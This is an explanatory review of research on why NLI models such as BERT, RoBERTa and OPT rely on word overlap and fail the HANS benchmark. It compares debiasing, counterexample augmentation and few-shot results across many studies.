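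Training on a selection of hard pairs, about a quarter of MNLI, gave RoBERTa-large good accuracy on both MNLI and HANS. When another 13% of the data was added, the model no longer did well on HANS. No selection of hard pairs gave BERT-base good accuracy on both, and selecting ambiguous pairs worked for neither model. The team suggests that the right selection is hard to find because MNLI contains so little evidence against its shortcuts. They also used HANS results to find it, so their method wouldn't help with a shortcut that has no test yet.

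In another experiment, the team changed characters in 30% of the content words in hard training pairs after four epochs. This reduces exact word overlap, so a model that relies on overlap should answer "entailment" less often. Instead, BERT-base became 18 to 36 points more accurate on entailments and 10 to 29 points less accurate on contradictions. "Entailment" seems to be its default answer when it can't process a difficult pair properly, which fits the high threshold it needed on HANS.

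### Weakening the pairs that the heuristic explains

Other methods keep every training pair but reduce the reward for getting the easy ones right. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, used three models. The first is a weak classifier that sees only features such as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. For pair $i$, $\beta_i$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label, so a high value means that overlap is enough to find the answer. The second, called the teacher, is BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way, and it gives each label $j$ a probability $\hat p_{i,j}$. The third is a new BERT-base that learns to match these adjusted probabilities:

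$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\hat p_{i,j}^{\,1-\beta_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{3}\hat p_{i,k}^{\,1-\beta_i}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives "entailment" a probability of 95% and the other labels 3% and 2%. If $\beta_i$ is 0.9, the new target for "entailment" is only 42%. If $\beta_i$ is 0.1, it is 93%. The new model still learns from the easy pair but isn't trained to be very confident about it.

On a counterexample, the weak classifier usually gives the correct label a low probability, so the target stays close to the teacher's prediction. This may limit the method, because BERT learns rare pairs late. If the teacher still predicts "entailment" on a counterexample, the new model is trained to make the same mistake.

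HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts, which gives easy pairs less influence on training, reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. In Utama and colleagues' ablations, reweighting examples without the softened targets raised HANS accuracy to 65.3%, about half of the full gain. Learning from the teacher without the overlap adjustment raised it to 64.4%.

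The method raised accuracy by 13.8 points on the subsequence part of HANS and 9.3 on the constituent part, but by only 0.9 on the lexical-overlap part. Multi-task training showed the opposite pattern. MNLI has few counterexamples of the subsequence and constituent types, so the gain probably comes less from those pairs than from the model becoming generally less confident when overlap is high.

Raising accuracy on HANS's non-entailment pairs can again lower accuracy on its entailment pairs. In Rajaee and colleagues' study, product of experts raised RoBERTa-base's non-entailment accuracy from 48.2% to 71.4% but lowered its entailment accuracy from 98.5% to 79.3%. The model's $d'$ fell from 2.1 to 1.4, so it became worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

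### Work from 2025 and 2026

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, changed the easy pairs themselves. They first trained TinyBERT on MNLI and treated the pairs it got right as easy. Whenever the main model trained on an easy pair, they blended its internal representation with that of a pair TinyBERT got wrong, choosing one with the same label:

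$$z_i = (1-\lambda)f(x_i) + \lambda f(x_j)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ represents the easy pair, $f(x_j)$ represents the difficult one, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, an entailment with high overlap might take on some features of one with low overlap, which makes overlap a less reliable clue to the label. The difficult pairs stay as they are.

| Model | HANS, ordinary fine-tuning | HANS, blended representations |
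|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.4% | 75.6% |
| BERT-large | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.7% | 80.1% |
| GPT-2-large | 70.8% | 77.4% |
| T5-large | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| T5-3B | 78.9% | 84.5% |

Every model improved, including T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. BERT-base gained the most and lost only 0.3 points on MNLI. In the same comparison, Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the pairs a first model gets wrong, brought BERT-base to 71.8% on HANS. Korakakis and colleagues report only overall HANS accuracy, so it is unclear how much of each gain comes from telling entailment and non-entailment apart better and how much from simply predicting non-entailment more often.

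They also tested how easily a simple classifier could recover information about word overlap from a model's representations. The classifier recovered it more easily after training with product of experts or with Utama and colleagues' method than after ordinary fine-tuning, even though both methods had raised HANS accuracy. These methods apparently change how a model uses word overlap without erasing the information. Blending made the information slightly harder to recover.

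Methods that favour difficult pairs also risk favouring mislabelled ones. When Korakakis and colleagues added errors to 5% of the training labels, their method scored 64.8% on MNLI, Just Train Twice scored 36.9% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning had scored 84.9% without the added errors. Such a large drop is surprising because MNLI's original labels already contain errors at about the same rate, so this comparison needs repeating.

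*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) rewrote training inputs in ways meant to preserve their labels. Training on all 12 kinds of rewrite raised overall HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, while training on automatically selected rewrites gave 62.3% to 62.8%. When the system searched the model's mistakes for shortcuts, it confirmed only differences of style and did not identify word overlap as the problem.

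More recent models appear in Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small subset of MNLI. Their method adds written advice to each training pair, with one version describing the right way to do the task and another describing a misleading shortcut. It then minimises

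$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_0 + \lambda(\mathcal L_+ - \gamma\mathcal L_-)$$

where $\mathcal L_0$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal L_+$ is the loss with the good advice, and $\mathcal L_-$ is the loss with the bad advice. The minus sign discourages the model from reaching the correct label when the text tells it to use the shortcut. The advice is absent at test time.

| Model | Training | MNLI | Entailment | Non-entailment |
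|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Good advice in the prompt | 91.7% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Good and bad advice in the loss | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Good advice in the prompt | 92.8% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Good and bad advice in the loss | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

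With ordinary fine-tuning, both models beat RoBERTa-large on MNLI but scored below the 56.5% that Reif and Schwartz measured for RoBERTa-large on the HANS non-entailments. Neither about 20 times as many parameters nor far more pretraining text prevented this.

One possible reason is the small training set. A random thousand MNLI pairs contain one or two full-overlap counterexamples on average, so these models may have seen very few. Another possible reason is that Gao and colleagues trained small added modules instead of all the models' weights. In *Generalization in NLI*, a different kind of added module lowered RoBERTa-large's HANS accuracy from 80% to 76%, and BERT-large's from 72% to 57%. Fine-tuning Llama or Qwen on all of MNLI, with and without its counterexamples, would show whether the lack of counterexamples is responsible.

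## Adding new counterexamples to the training set

Giving extra weight to MNLI's own counterexamples can't help with sentence types for which the dataset has almost none. Researchers can instead write new counterexamples and choose their type and number. If the pretrained model stays the same, any improvement must come from the fine-tuning data.

### Training on pairs built like HANS

In the original HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 extra training pairs from the 30 HANS templates without reusing any test pair. Adding them made MNLI about 8% larger. BERT-base then scored a rounded 100% on both halves of all three parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

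ESIM, which lacks BERT's pretraining, did just as well, scoring 99% on one of the six groups of pairs and 100% on the rest. So a model can pass HANS without that pretraining if it trains on about a thousand examples of every template. DA still got only 26% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right, because it ignores word order.

These perfect scores could mean that the models had simply learned the 30 templates. To find out, McCoy and colleagues trained each model five more times, leaving out six different templates each time, and tested it on the ones it had missed. Averaging their results over all the templates gives:

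| Model | Non-entailment, MNLI only | Non-entailment, withheld templates | Entailment, MNLI only | Entailment, withheld templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 1% | 35% | 99% | 71% |
| BERT-base | 12% | 56% | 97% | 73% |

Some of what both models learned carried over to new templates, but both also began to reject valid inferences. BERT scores 21 points higher than ESIM on the withheld non-entailments, although the two did equally well when trained on every template. BERT's pretraining may therefore help more with extending a pattern to others than with learning it in the first place. However, the two models also have different architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

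Results varied widely between templates, which the averages don't show. BERT transferred well to sentences that begin with an adverb, even though it wasn't trained on any. It correctly rejected 84% of pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors" and accepted 96% of those with words like "certainly". But it rejected nearly every pair in which the hypothesis came from a clause after a word like "unless" or "because", including all of the false pairs ("unless") and 97% of the true ones ("because").

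The results were worst for passives. When the training set lacked passive examples that are entailments, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors", accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. The training set still contained passives that are not entailments, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned to predict non-entailment for every passive premise. When the training set instead lacked only the non-entailed passives, BERT got 0% of those right. It apparently replaced the overlap heuristic with an equally crude rule about passives.

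### Two explanations for BERT's failure

Adding 30,000 pairs shows that BERT-base can learn to pass HANS, but it doesn't show why the model fails after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested two explanations for this failure. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that pretraining has not given BERT the syntactic information it needs. The missed connection hypothesis is that BERT has this information, but MNLI contains too few examples showing that syntax matters for inference.

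If BERT already has the syntactic information but hasn't learned to use it for inference, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on that construction and on others. If it lacks the information, it should need many examples of each construction and generalise little. Each hypothesis could also be right about a different part of grammar.

Min and colleagues made their examples from MNLI itself, mainly by swapping subjects and objects. For example, they took the MNLI hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", discarded its original premise, and used the hypothesis as a new premise. Swapping its subject and object gave the new hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled the pair neutral. The two sentences have the same words, apart from the verb ending, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

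The method produces some odd sentences, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", and some wrong labels. For example, "The buyer met the seller" does entail "The seller met the buyer". A model could also learn to reject many of the inverted hypotheses just because they are implausible. That wouldn't help it on HANS, where both word orders are plausible.

The team added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI. The largest set is only 0.3% the size of MNLI. They fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs, 15 times with each set, and used McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 runs on ordinary MNLI as the baseline.

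| Added pairs | MNLI | Lexical overlap, entailment | Lexical overlap, non-entailment | Subsequence, non-entailment | Constituent, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| 101 | 84% | 93% | 46% | 9% | 17% |
| 405 | 84% | 77% | 71% | 25% | 23% |
| 1,215 | 84% | 77% | 73% | 23% | 18% |

Accuracy on lexical-overlap non-entailments rose from 28% to 73%, and MNLI accuracy didn't change. Most of the gain came from the first 405 pairs, about one for every thousand in MNLI. This favours the missed connection hypothesis, since so few sentences could hardly teach BERT English grammar from scratch.

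But accuracy on true entailments fell by 19 points on the lexical-overlap part and by 14 on the subsequence part, so overall HANS accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%. On the lexical-overlap part, $d'$, the measure of separation, rose only from about 1.2 to 1.4. Much of the 45-point gain came from BERT answering "entailment" less often.

As a control, Min and colleagues shuffled the words of both sentences in ordinary MNLI pairs and assigned random labels. This could have taught BERT that it can't draw reliable inferences without word order. But accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments was 26%, 19% and 35% with the three set sizes, no clear improvement on the baseline. The benefit of inversion must therefore come from what the inverted pairs show about how word order affects meaning. This fits the missed connection hypothesis but doesn't rule out the other one.

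### Transfer to other sentence types

The inverted pairs closely resemble one HANS template, the subject/object swap, so improvement on that template alone could be practice. The other templates are a better test. These are the results for the lexical-overlap part, without augmentation and with 1,215 inverted pairs:

| Type and example of a false pair | False pairs rejected, before | After | True pairs accepted, before | After |
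|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap: The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 19% | 100% | no such pairs | no such pairs |
| Prepositional phrase: The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clause: The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
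| Conjunction: The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passive: The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% |

The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses are the best evidence for the missed connection hypothesis, because the added examples targeted neither construction. BERT's rejection rate rose by about 50 percentage points on pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, but by only 10 to 14 points on pairs where it does.

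The result for passives instead supports the representational inadequacy hypothesis. Even after augmentation, BERT rejected only 13% of the false passives, and Min and colleagues suggest that its pretraining gives it a weak grasp of this construction. Augmentation with passive sentences left accuracy on the false passives at 1%. But those added pairs had a passive hypothesis, whereas the HANS pairs have a passive premise, so BERT may have failed to generalize from one to the other.

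BERT can learn to classify passives from enough direct examples, as it did when trained on the 30,000 HANS-like pairs. ESIM could learn to do so too, so that result doesn't show that BERT had already learned how passives work during pretraining.

Min and colleagues think the inverted sentences led BERT to use abstract syntactic knowledge, but a simpler rule would produce much of the same pattern. Suppose BERT learned to accept a hypothesis only if its words come in the same order as in the premise. It would then reject all the false pairs in the table except the passive, where "senators", "helped" and "managers" keep their order. It would also accept the false pairs in the subsequence and constituent parts, since their hypotheses are unbroken runs of premise words, and BERT does still accept about 80% of those pairs.

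This rule would also explain why BERT now accepts 87% of the false passive pairs but only 67% of the true ones, since the two nouns change places in a true pair.

Yet BERT can't be following the rule strictly, since it still accepts most true passives. It also rejects 50% of pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary", up from 2%, even though the shared words are in the same order in both sentences. The missed connection hypothesis therefore seems right about word order, which BERT had made little use of in its inferences. It is less clear how much the inverted pairs also made it use grammatical structure.

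### How many examples BERT needs

*Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) tested smaller numbers of HANS-like pairs. The team added either 100 or 1,000 random HANS training pairs to MNLI, which is about 3 or 33 per template, and fine-tuned BERT-base five times with each set. With their standard loss function, the averages were:

| Added pairs | HANS overall | Entailment | Non-entailment |
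|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 99.6% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 60.8% | 95.2% | 26.3% |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.4% |

With 100 added pairs, BERT predicted non-entailment more often for both entailed and non-entailed pairs, and its $d'$ stayed at about 1.0. With 1,000, its $d'$ rose to about 3.2, so it had learned to tell the two kinds apart. MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84% throughout. With 100 pairs, accuracy on lexical-overlap non-entailments had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs, so a few examples per template improved some runs but not others.

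A thousand pairs spread over all 30 templates raised overall accuracy to 94%, while Min and colleagues' 1,215 inverted pairs raised it to only 62%. The two teams' different stopping rules could hardly explain a 32-point gap. The sentence types covered by the added pairs matter more here than the number of pairs. The gap also suggests that most of the near-perfect score in the HANS-like experiments comes from training on the templates.

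Tu and colleagues measured learning speed by training several pretrained models directly on up to 11,990 HANS pairs and testing them on the rest. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy. They repeated this with 11,990 pairs from PAWS, the paraphrase dataset whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words. Accuracy rose slowly and only reached around 90% with the full set.

Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to the sentences in PAWS, which are longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2 in HANS) and grammatically more complex. They also don't come from a handful of templates. In the HANS experiment, the training and test pairs came from the same 30 patterns, with about 400 training pairs for each. The fast learning curve therefore shows how many examples a model needs to learn these patterns, probably far fewer than it would need to handle word overlap in ordinary text.

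### Broader training data

Another approach is to add varied examples that weren't designed to resemble HANS. If these raise HANS accuracy, the improvement can't come from training on HANS templates.

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) began with the quarter of MNLI pairs on which RoBERTa-large's confidence in the correct label varied most during training. For each pair, they found four similar pairs with the same label and asked GPT-3 to write new pairs that followed the same pattern. They kept the new pairs that RoBERTa-large was most uncertain about, and crowdworkers checked and labelled them.

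They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for five epochs on different training sets:

| Training set | Pairs | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% |
| MNLI plus Tailor | 485,000 | 79.0% |
| MNLI, SNLI and ANLI | 943,000 | 78.7% |
| MNLI plus WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% |
| MNLI with a random part replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 83.1% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% |

Replacing about a quarter of MNLI with WANLI raised HANS accuracy by 5 points. Training on WANLI alone raised it by 11 points, and RoBERTa-large then got at least 79% of the non-entailment pairs right. The best training set is the smallest, so the number of pairs can't explain these gains. ANLI, which people wrote to fool existing models, didn't help when added to MNLI with SNLI. Tailor didn't help much either, although its pairs are SNLI examples altered to have high overlap.

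The same WANLI pairs help much less when the model also trains on all of MNLI, possibly because MNLI brings back thousands of pairs on which the overlap heuristic works. If so, the proportion of counterexamples matters as well as their number. But the model also takes nearly five times as many training steps on the combined set as on WANLI alone. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the parts of their method separately.

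*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) also used a language model, but selected pairs by measuring simple cues such as overlap. For a cue $x$ that occurs in $n$ pairs, the team compared the share with a given label $l$ to the one third expected by chance:

$$z(x,l) = \frac{\hat p(l \mid x) - \frac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\,/\,n}}$$

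A cue unrelated to the label would usually give a value between −2 and 2. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419 MNLI pairs with full overlap, of which 2,158 are entailments, and this gives a value of about 58. The team generated new pairs with GPT-2 and discarded those that would strengthen the most biased cues. They also used a RoBERTa-large model to filter out pairs whose labels looked wrong.

Adding the remaining pairs nearly doubled the size of MNLI and raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 54.4% to 62.6%. Removing biased pairs from MNLI before adding the new ones raised accuracy further, to 67.7%. This again suggests that pairs supporting the heuristic can limit a model's HANS accuracy even when the training set contains more counterexamples. But removing pairs lowered accuracy on the MNLI development set from 83.9% to 82.6%, whereas adding pairs alone raised it to 84.7%.

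Another approach adds information about grammar to the existing training pairs instead of adding new pairs. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) appended to each MNLI training sentence a list of up to three of its verbs, with who did each action and to whom. The test sentences had no such list. BERT-base's accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS rose from 62.9% to 69.8%, but chance could explain this gain, because there were only five runs and the standard deviation was 6 to 8 points.

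A similar idea failed in 2025. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* added a fuller description of each sentence's meaning to BERT-base's input, in both training and testing. HANS accuracy fell from 52% to between 47% and 49% because the models rejected too many true entailments. The paper also cites Min and colleagues' best overall result, 65% with a mixture of inverted and passive sentences, but didn't repeat that experiment.

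### Gains for more strongly pretrained models

If richer pretraining already lets a model learn from MNLI's few counterexamples, adding more should help it less. Two studies added the same material to the training data of several models. The overall accuracies below for the predicate-argument method are averages across the three parts of HANS.

| Added material | Model | HANS before | HANS after | Share of errors removed |
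|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs | BERT-base | 54.4% | 62.6% | 18% |
| Generated pairs | RoBERTa-base | 71.2% | 76.2% | 17% |
| Generated pairs | RoBERTa-large | 75.7% | 78.7% | 12% |
| Generated pairs | ALBERT-xxlarge | 76.3% | 79.1% | 12% |
| Predicate-argument summaries | BERT-base | 57.0% | 60.5% | 8% |
| Predicate-argument summaries | XLNet | 63.4% | 64.5% | 3% |
| Predicate-argument summaries | RoBERTa | 72.0% | 70.1% | none |

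In both studies, the models that started with higher accuracy gained fewer points. But adding the generated pairs removed almost the same share of errors for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, so much of the difference in points reflects how many errors each model made beforehand. The smaller share removed for the two largest models is only weak evidence of a diminishing benefit, because RoBERTa-large's gain is less than two standard errors and ALBERT-xxlarge, the largest ALBERT model, had only one run. Liu and colleagues separately found a similar gain of 2.4 points when they added the same pairs to RoBERTa-large's training set.

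Moosavi and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't help when a model is already fairly robust. But the same RoBERTa model improved when they used the method on SWAG, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a sentence. One of their tests adds a wrong continuation that swaps the subject and object of the first sentence. RoBERTa's accuracy on this test rose from 49.1% to 60.9%, and BERT's from 27.7% to 47.1%. So such methods can still help models with better pretraining.

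The WANLI results also show that RoBERTa-large still has much room to improve on HANS after training on MNLI. Training it on WANLI instead removed about half of its HANS errors, more than any added material in the table did for any model. Min and colleagues tested only BERT-base, so it is uncertain whether a few hundred inverted sentences would help RoBERTa less than BERT.

Fine-tuning data can also matter more than pretraining. BERT-base fine-tuned with 1,000 added HANS pairs scores 94%, while RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI alone scores 76% to 78%. But a high score is weaker evidence of how a model handles other sentences when the model was trained on the test's own templates. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons, which HANS does not contain, such as "X is not more nasty than Y", where reversing the two sides changes the meaning. After training on the 30,000 HANS-like pairs,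 BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It still got all the entailments right, so the gains did not come only from predicting non-entailment more often. The team suspects that accuracy improved less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

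## Pretrained models that see few or no MNLI examples

The HANS score of a model fine-tuned on all of MNLI reflects both its pretraining and the counterexamples in MNLI. To test pretraining alone, researchers can show a pretrained model so few MNLI examples that they probably include no counterexamples. If the model still rejects the false pairs in HANS, it must be using something it learned in pretraining.

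A random sample of 128 MNLI pairs is small enough. Even on Tu and colleagues' high count of 727 full-overlap counterexamples, the average number in such a sample is

$$128 \times \frac{727}{392{,}702} \approx 0.24$$

About four in five samples of this size contain none. On McCoy and colleagues' count of 261, the average is 0.09.

With so few labels, researchers usually rely on prompting, which rewrites the task as the kind of text prediction used in pretraining. A zero-shot prompt contains only the pair to be judged. In-context learning adds a few solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights, while few-shot fine-tuning uses such examples to update the weights.

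### RoBERTa-large after a few hundred examples

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) put a gap between the premise and the hypothesis, as in "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." They compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) and "no" (contradiction) in the gap. They then fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 MNLI pairs per label with the same prompt.

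| Model | MNLI, zero-shot | HANS, zero-shot | MNLI, 512 per label | HANS, 512 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 43.5% | 55.9% | 63.2% | 50.1% |
| BERT-large | 45.3% | 55.4% | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 58.1% | 74.4% | 49.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1% | 62.6% | 84.3% | 54.8% |

Every model got better at MNLI and worse at HANS. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, RoBERTa-large's median accuracy on non-entailment pairs fell below 10%, while its accuracy on entailment pairs reached 100%. Three other prompts gave nearly the same result.

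The largest sample has 1,536 pairs. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, it contains on average about one full-overlap counterexample and about eight full-overlap entailments, so it offers almost no evidence against the heuristic. More passes through the data didn't help. When Utama and colleagues trained on 32 pairs per label for up to 50 epochs, non-entailment accuracy dropped early and stayed low. With the full training set, however, long fine-tuning raises HANS accuracy. This difference would be expected if the late improvement depends on counterexamples, which small samples rarely contain.

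Utama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning destroys useful knowledge from pretraining. To limit the damage, they added a penalty for moving the weights $\theta_i$ away from their pretrained values $\theta_i^*$:

$$\mathcal L = \alpha \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ rises during training so that the task loss gradually outweighs the penalty. With 512 pairs per label, the penalty raised RoBERTa-large's HANS accuracy from 54.8% to 60.2% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 82.7%. Freezing the lowest 18 layers gave 61.6% on HANS but only 76.5% on MNLI.

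The fall in RoBERTa-large's HANS accuracy could come from a greater tendency to answer "yes" rather than a loss of knowledge. Suppose the zero-shot model was 62.6% accurate on each half of HANS, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.6. If it still separated entailments from non-entailments equally well after fine-tuning but accepted 99% of the entailments, its overall accuracy would fall to about 52%. The fine-tuned model scored 54.8%, so its ability to separate them may not have declined.

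RoBERTa-large scores much higher on HANS when fine-tuned on all of MNLI than on a small sample. With an ordinary output layer instead of a prompt, it scored 52.6% after training on 1,536 pairs, compared with 76% to 78% in the studies that used the full training set, which is about 250 times larger and contains hundreds of counterexamples.

### Zero-shot accuracy near 50%

Rajaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT-base in 2022 and reported both halves of HANS:

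| MNLI pairs per label | MNLI | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

Before any fine-tuning, BERT-base got 53.1% of the non-entailment pairs right, close to the 50% expected from random guessing but far more than the 12% that McCoy and colleagues found after training on all of MNLI. The zero-shot model answered "entailment" for 57.5% of the entailment pairs and 46.9% of the non-entailment pairs, a gap of about 11 points. Because HANS has 30 templates, a preference for one answer on a few of them could produce such a gap.

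The way a study combines the labels can also make an uncertain model look better than it is. Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "maybe" and "no" to get the probability of non-entailment. A model that gave "yes," "maybe" and "no" equal probability would therefore label every HANS pair as non-entailment and score 100% on the half where the heuristic fails.

BERT-base's $d'$ was about 0.3 both before fine-tuning and after 32 pairs per label. The drop from 53.1% to 3.3% therefore reflects a change in how often the model answered "entailment", with no clear loss of skill. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The zero-shot result fits this, but a bias would be hard to see in a model that can hardly do the task.

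BERT-base also learned the heuristic from very little evidence. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, a sample with 32 pairs per label contains an average of about 0.5 entailment pairs with full overlap and almost no counterexamples, so BERT-base must have extrapolated from pairs with partial overlap. It wasn't answering "yes" to everything, which would have scored only about 33% on MNLI. Pretraining may therefore make similarity between sentences an easy cue to learn, even if the pretrained model doesn't yet connect it with "yes".

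Rajaee and colleagues also drew samples in which four levels of overlap, from none to full, were equally common for each label, so about a quarter of the non-entailments should have had full overlap. With 512 pairs per label, BERT-base got 15.8% of the HANS non-entailments right instead of 0.1%, but its entailment accuracy fell to 86.8%, and its overall accuracy was only 51.3%. It had reached only 53% on MNLI, so a high share of counterexamples apparently doesn't help much when the model has barely learned the task.

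### OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters

BERT and RoBERTa are small by later standards. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested seven sizes of OPT, Meta's family of next-word predictors, all pretrained on the same text. They fine-tuned each model with a prompt for 40 epochs on each of ten different samples of 16 MNLI pairs, then tested it on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

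They saved several checkpoints from each run and compared ways of choosing one. The averages below are approximate because they combine OPT-30B's published in-context learning score with the published differences between methods.

| Model | HANS lexical overlap, checkpoint chosen by MNLI accuracy | HANS lexical overlap, checkpoint chosen by HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 50% | 51% |
| OPT-350M | 50% | 51% |
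| OPT-1.3B | 52% | 56% |
| OPT-2.7B | 51% | 55% |
| OPT-6.7B | 60% | 63% |
| OPT-13B | 61% | 65% |
| OPT-30B | 57% | 67% |

The smallest models stay at chance however the checkpoint is chosen, and the three largest score above it. Sixteen random MNLI pairs contain about 0.03 counterexamples on average, so the larger models' advantage can't come from learning more efficiently from counterexamples. It must come from what they learned in pretraining or from using ordinary examples better.

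The larger models also improved when the team raised the number of training pairs to 128, even with checkpoints chosen by MNLI accuracy. The smallest OPT models got better at MNLI but not at HANS, much like RoBERTa-large. Mosbach and colleagues think size explains why their results differ from those of Utama and colleagues, whose RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million parameters. OPT-350M's failure to improve on HANS fits this explanation, but the two studies also used different kinds of models, labels and rules for choosing checkpoints.

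Choosing checkpoints by their HANS results rather than their MNLI results helps OPT-30B most, by about 10 points. But it gives the researchers information that the training pairs don't contain. They found that 50 random HANS pairs were enough to pick good checkpoints of OPT-13B. About 25 of those pairs would be full-overlap counterexamples, roughly a hundred times as many as in 128 random MNLI pairs. The column for MNLI-chosen checkpoints is therefore the fairer test of pretraining. Keeping the last checkpoint usually gave poor HANS results after training on MNLI, though not after training on RTE, a smaller inference dataset.

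Mosbach and colleagues also departed from most HANS studies by removing the neutral pairs from MNLI, leaving only entailment and contradiction. This makes the task easier to learn from 16 examples, since guessing gives about 50% accuracy instead of 33%. It might also have made HANS harder, because many HANS hypotheses are unsupported by the premise but don't contradict it. However, when the team kept the neutral pairs and merged them with the contradictions, HANS accuracy tracked MNLI accuracy even more closely, so removing neutral pairs doesn't explain the large models' success. Removing them also adds few counterexamples to the training sample. Even if all 727 counterexamples in MNLI were contradictions, a balanced sample of 128 pairs would contain only 0.36 of them on average.

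Scores of 57% to 67% are modest. On the same part of HANS, Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of MNLI, averaged 96% across the two halves. Newer models don't clearly do better with small samples. Those in Boglioni and colleagues' 2025 study scored at most 62% on HANS.

### Megatron-Turing NLG during and after pretraining

With in-context learning on MNLI examples, OPT-30B scored 71.4% on MNLI but only 56.7% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Mosbach and colleagues quote scores of 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

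Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, learned to predict the next word from 270 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2022, its developers published HANS results for the finished model and for copies saved earlier in pretraining. They took the solved examples in their prompts from HANS's training set but excluded any built from the same template as the pair being tested.

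| Model | No examples | One example | Best result with several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 51.6% | 60.0% | 73.2% |

HANS accuracy increased with the amount of pretraining. Most of the saved copies did best with two examples in the prompt, and further examples tended to lower their accuracy. Only the copy with the most pretraining kept improving with more examples. This comparison comes closer to isolating pretraining than one between BERT and RoBERTa, because the architecture and the source of the text stay the same. But the later copies were trained on more text and for more steps, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

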